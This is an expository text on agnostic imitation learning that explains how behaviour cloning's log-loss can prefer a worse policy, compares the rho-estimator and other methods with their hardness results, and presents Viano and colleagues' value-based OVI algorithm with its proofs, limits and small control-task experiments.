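Most guarantees for behaviour cloning and DAgger assume that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, but in practice it often does not. In distillation, for example, developers train a small language model to copy a large one, and there may be no setting of the small model's weights that reproduces the large model's answers. A robot with only a camera may have to copy a controller that reads exact object positions from a simulator. The learner can then aim only to do nearly as well as the best policy in $\Pi$, a goal that Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, calls agnostic.

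The horizon-free guarantee for behaviour cloning does not apply to this goal, because when $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy, the policy with the highest likelihood may perform poorly.

### A likelihood that picks the wrong policy

Suppose an expert drives the same 100-step route every day. A trip earns 1 if the car makes no wrong move and 0 otherwise. On one day in a thousand, a bridge is closed and the expert takes a detour. The learner can choose between two policies. Policy A drives perfectly on ordinary days, but on closure days it gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.01 at every step. Policy B handles closures perfectly, but on ordinary days its first move is wrong with probability 1/5. Policy A fails on 0.1 per cent of trips and Policy B on about 20 per cent.

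The average log-loss per demonstration is $0.001\times100\times\log100\approx0.46$ for A and $0.999\times\log(5/4)\approx0.22$ for B, so with enough data, behaviour cloning picks B. The log-loss penalizes A at all 100 steps of a detour, although a trip can fail only once. If the detour had 48 steps or fewer, behaviour cloning would pick A.

More data makes the learner more likely to pick B, the worse option. With 100 demonstrations, there is a 90 per cent chance that none contains a closure, in which case the learner picks A. With 10,000, it picks B about 97 per cent of the time.

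The example adapts a construction by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the damage by the factor $C$ in

$$D^2(P_E,P_{\hat\pi})\ \le\ C\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(P_E,P_\pi)+\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows},$$

where $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, as before. In the example, this distance is 0.002 for A and 0.21 for B, so choosing B costs a factor of about 105.

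Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for the log-loss can grow in proportion to $H\log W$, even with unlimited data, where $W$ is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a candidate policy's. If a candidate gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, $W$ is infinite and no finite factor holds.

### An estimator that limits the weight of each trajectory

A different estimator achieves a constant factor. The $\rho$-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, solves

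$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i}\tau\Bigl(\frac{p_i(\pi)}{p_i(\pi')}\Bigr),\qquad \tau(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt x}{1+\sqrt x}.$$

Here $p_i(\pi)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the $H$ actions in demonstration $i$. Since $\tau$ lies between $-1$ and 1, no single demonstration can dominate the sum. When A is compared with B, a closure day contributes almost 1, in B's favour. An ordinary day has a ratio of $1/0.8=1.25$ and contributes $-0.056$, in A's favour. The average is about $-0.055$, so the estimator picks A.

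This is a min-max problem, but both players choose policies. It needs no reward class and no access to the environment, because the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio. If $-\log$ replaces $\tau$, the opponent's choice no longer affects the answer and the method reduces to behaviour cloning. Limiting each trajectory's influence therefore requires the opponent.

The $\rho$-estimator is impractical for large policy classes because it has to optimize a product of $H$ ratios against an opponent. Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse methods that need less computation. The table gives their factors up to constants, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

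| Method | Factor $C$ | Requirement or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | $H\log W/\delta$ | Finite $W$ |
| Log-loss on separate parts of the data, then a $\rho$-estimator to choose among the results | $H\log W$ | Finite $W$ |
| Log-loss with the expert's probabilities mixed in | $H\log(Hn)/\delta$ | The expert's probability for each recorded action |
| $\rho$-estimator | Constant | Impractical min-max search |
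| $\rho$-estimator on chunks of $K$ tokens | $H/K$ | Two possible tokens, linear models, and running time that grows quickly with $K$ |

The second method guards against an unlucky sample. If each part contains 100 trips, most parts return A, and the $\rho$-estimator compares only a few finished policies. The third method suits distillation, where the teacher network's probabilities are available. It prevents a rare, nearly impossible action from producing an enormous loss.

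### What efficient algorithms cannot achieve

Most of these methods still have a factor that grows with $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any method that fits the policy by minimizing a sum of separate losses, one for each step. The result holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, and for some interactive methods that train one step at a time. However, the best policy in their construction is almost perfect, with a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$. At $H=20$, that is about one in a million, so a learner that does 20 times worse still does very well. They acknowledge that a stronger construction would be of interest.

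A second result applies to all polynomial-time algorithms for learning models in which a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of known features. Fitting such a model by log-loss is easy. But if learning parities with noise, a standard cryptographic problem, is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can have a factor that grows more slowly than every power of $H$. The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$, and its proof does not cover learners that see the expert's probabilities.

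These results assume that any difference between trajectory distributions could reduce the learner's reward. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this may be too pessimistic when the reward has known structure. A learner that knows which differences affect the reward could ignore the rest.

### What DAgger corrects

The usual remedy for a policy that drifts into unfamiliar states is to query the expert. DAgger refits the policy to the expert's answers in states the learner has reached, which keeps the imitation gap within $\varepsilon\kappa H$ if the learner disagrees with the expert at rate $\varepsilon$. But if the policy class is too weak to represent the expert's policy, $\varepsilon$ has a positive minimum that more queries cannot reduce.

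DAgger also counts disagreements with the expert regardless of how much return each one loses. Suppose a small network can represent only two policies. One picks a different lane from the expert's, but an equally good one, at 10 per cent of steps. The other picks the expert's lane but runs a red light at 2 per cent of steps, losing 5 units of return each time. Over 100 steps the first loses nothing and the second loses 10 units, yet DAgger selects the second because it disagrees with the expert less often.

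AggreVaTe avoids this mistake only because the expert supplies the value of each action. Viano and colleagues ask the expert only for actions, and have the learner search a class $\mathcal Q$ of value functions for those that best explain these actions. Their central assumption is that $\mathcal Q$ contains the expert's Q-function, and the learner doesn't need a policy class that contains the expert's policy.

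### When values are simpler than actions

One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. The learner sees an image of $n$ bits and chooses among three actions. Two are safe and equally valuable to the expert, and the third is unsafe. The expert chooses between the safe actions using a hidden bit, which is computed from the image by a complicated rule. The rule could be any that assigns half the images to each value of the bit. If a policy class covers every such rule, specifying one of its policies takes at least $2^n-n-1$ bits, which is more than a million for a 20-bit image. The expert's Q-function only has to separate the safe actions from the unsafe one, so it is the same for every rule, and a class with two parameters contains it.

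The example is about what the learner can represent, not how hard it is to act well. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that always taking the first action earns twice the expert's return in all these problems.

They show that when the expert is optimal, the class of value functions never needs to be larger than the policy class $\Pi$. They replace each policy in $\Pi$ with a function that equals the largest possible return on every action the policy might take and zero on every other action. Policies that differ only in how often they take the same actions are replaced by the same function. The resulting class may not contain the expert's true Q-function, but it preserves the comparisons that their algorithm needs.

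This conversion fails when the expert makes mistakes. If an expert takes a good action 90 per cent of the time and a worthless one 10 per cent of the time, the new function rates both equally. A learner that relies on it takes each action half the time and loses 0.4 units of return per step.

Value functions also do not compensate for missing information. Suppose the learner's camera cannot distinguish two junctions. This is harmless if both turns are equally good at each junction, but if the correct turn differs between them, the expert's Q-values differ too, and no function of the camera image can match them at both.

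### OVI, one time step at a time

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, solves the game over the expert's Q-values that Swamy and colleagues described. It works forwards through the episode. For each step $h$, it does the following:

1. Run the finished policies for steps 1 to $h-1$ many times, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached at step $h$.
2. Start from a policy $\pi_1$ that chooses every action with equal probability.
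3. In round $k$, find the function $Q_k$ in the class that most favours the expert's actions over those of $\pi_k$ in the labelled states.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with high values, $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}$.
5. After $K$ rounds, fix the average of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ as the policy for step $h$.

The proof uses the expansion of the imitation gap over the learner's states. For a policy $\pi$ at step $h$, let

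$$L_h(\pi,Q)=\mathbb E_{s}\Bigl[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_E}Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}Q(s,a)\Bigr],$$

where $s$ comes from the learner's finished policies for earlier steps. The gap is the sum of $L_h(\hat\pi_h,Q_h^{\pi_E})$ over the steps. Leaving out sampling error, each term satisfies

$$L_h(\hat\pi_h,Q_h^{\pi_E})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_h(\pi_k,Q_h^{\pi_E})\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_h(\pi_k,Q_k)\ \le\ G\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{K}},$$

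where $G$ is the largest total reward. The equality holds because $\hat\pi_h$ is the average policy. The first inequality holds because $Q_k$ is the worst function for $\pi_k$ in a class that contains the expert's Q-function, and this is the only place where the proof needs that assumption. The second is the regret bound for the exponential update in step 4, which holds in every state whatever functions the opponent chooses.

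Training the learner against an opponent does not require knowing which Q-function is right. The learner may break ties differently from the expert, so it can match the expert's return without matching the expert's actions.

OVI's query bound includes no policy class. For $G=1$, it is the $H^5\log|\mathcal A|\log|\mathcal Q|/\varepsilon^4$ given earlier. With two actions, $H=100$, $\log|\mathcal Q|=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is about 22 quadrillion queries, and the number of environment steps may be $H$ times as large. If $\mathcal Q$ is convex, the power of $\varepsilon$ falls from four to two because an average of Q-functions stays in the class.

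OVI must store a separate policy for each step. In a variant, Q-OVI, the Q-player runs the no-regret algorithm and the policy player plays the best response. Q-OVI needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries and learner runs, and one version produces a single policy for all steps. However, Q-OVI keeps a weight for every function in a finite grid over $\mathcal Q$, which is not feasible for neural networks.

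### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

Offline learners cannot rely on the same assumption, because the number of demonstrations they need can grow with the number of states, even for the two-function classes mentioned earlier. Viano and colleagues prove a stronger result for methods that, like SPOIL and IQ-Learn, compute the policy from Q-values alone, by a softmax or a similar formula. Such a method can lose at least a quarter of the largest possible return even with unlimited demonstrations.

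In an example with three states, one action leads from the start state to the left state and another leads to the right state. In each of those two states, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The expert always goes left and then takes the rewarded action. The learner has two candidate Q-functions, which both identify the rewarded action in the left state but disagree about the right state.

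Because the expert would also act correctly on the right, both candidates give the two first actions the same value. A policy computed from these values goes right half the time. No demonstration shows what to do on the right, so in at least one of the two possible problems the learner chooses the wrong action there at least half the time. The expected loss is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$.

Behaviour cloning has no difficulty here, because it copies the first action and never moves right. OVI does move right, but a single answer from the expert there identifies the correct Q-function. When Viano and colleagues ran a similar test 500 times, OVI's average loss fell to zero, while SPOIL's stayed constant.

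The theorem shows that SPOIL and IQ-Learn can fail even when the learner's function class contains the expert's Q-function. They may still succeed, because a large neural network can usually represent functions that rank the expert's first action higher, and the learner may find one of them. Viano and colleagues also prove that SPOIL can succeed without its usual assumption about the learner's own Q-functions if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the learner's states well enough. They do not consider such coverage easy to obtain.

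### Experiments with narrow networks

Viano and colleagues tested the theory on four small control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a pendulum. Each expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units. In the main comparison, behaviour cloning and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled a trajectory generated by the learner. Every result is an average over 50 random seeds.

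Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks at the full width of 64, but their returns fell as the networks became narrower. OVI had the best overall results at every width and still did well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

Whether values or queries mattered more depended on the task. On the pole and the two-link arm, both value-based methods clearly beat the two that copy actions. On the spacecraft and the pendulum, the two interactive methods did best. These results fit the idea that OVI benefits from both values and queries, but they don't show why one mattered more on a given task.

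The version of OVI in these tests also differed considerably from the one in the theorem. It trained one policy for all time steps and collected a new trajectory with the latest policy in each round, much as DAgger does. It used 50 inner rounds, while the theory requires about 2.8 million per step in the numerical example above. The exact algorithm can store its policy as a sum of many Q-functions, but the tested version approximated that policy with a single network. The results therefore support value-based interaction more directly than the theorem.

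In a separate synthetic test, the expert could be following any of a very large number of optimal policies. OVI's imitation gap shrank much faster than DAgger's, although OVI's trajectories stayed the same distance from the expert's. DAgger's trajectories gradually moved closer to the expert's, which the task did not require.

### Experts that can answer

OVI can work with a weaker model, but the expert must remain available during training. A human driver would have to judge thousands of situations that the learner got into, possibly including dangerous ones. Developers already use teacher networks to label a student's text automatically, an arrangement called on-policy distillation. There, the min-max structure may be worth its extra computation because the student is usually too small to copy the teacher exactly.

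Viano and colleagues show that, for language models that reason before answering, OVI replaces a search over complete responses with a sequence of single-token choices. The student must then represent the value of each partial response, which is harder than scoring a finished answer. Viano and colleagues have not tested OVI on language models.

Queries can also help methods that copy actions. Viano and colleagues report that Zhang, Gai and colleagues, in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026), prove that without realizability, offline imitation must depend on how well the expert's data cover the learner's behaviour. On-policy distillation can avoid this dependence if the teacher's token scores align with the reward. Their student models could match the teacher's accuracy while assigning very different probabilities to the next token.
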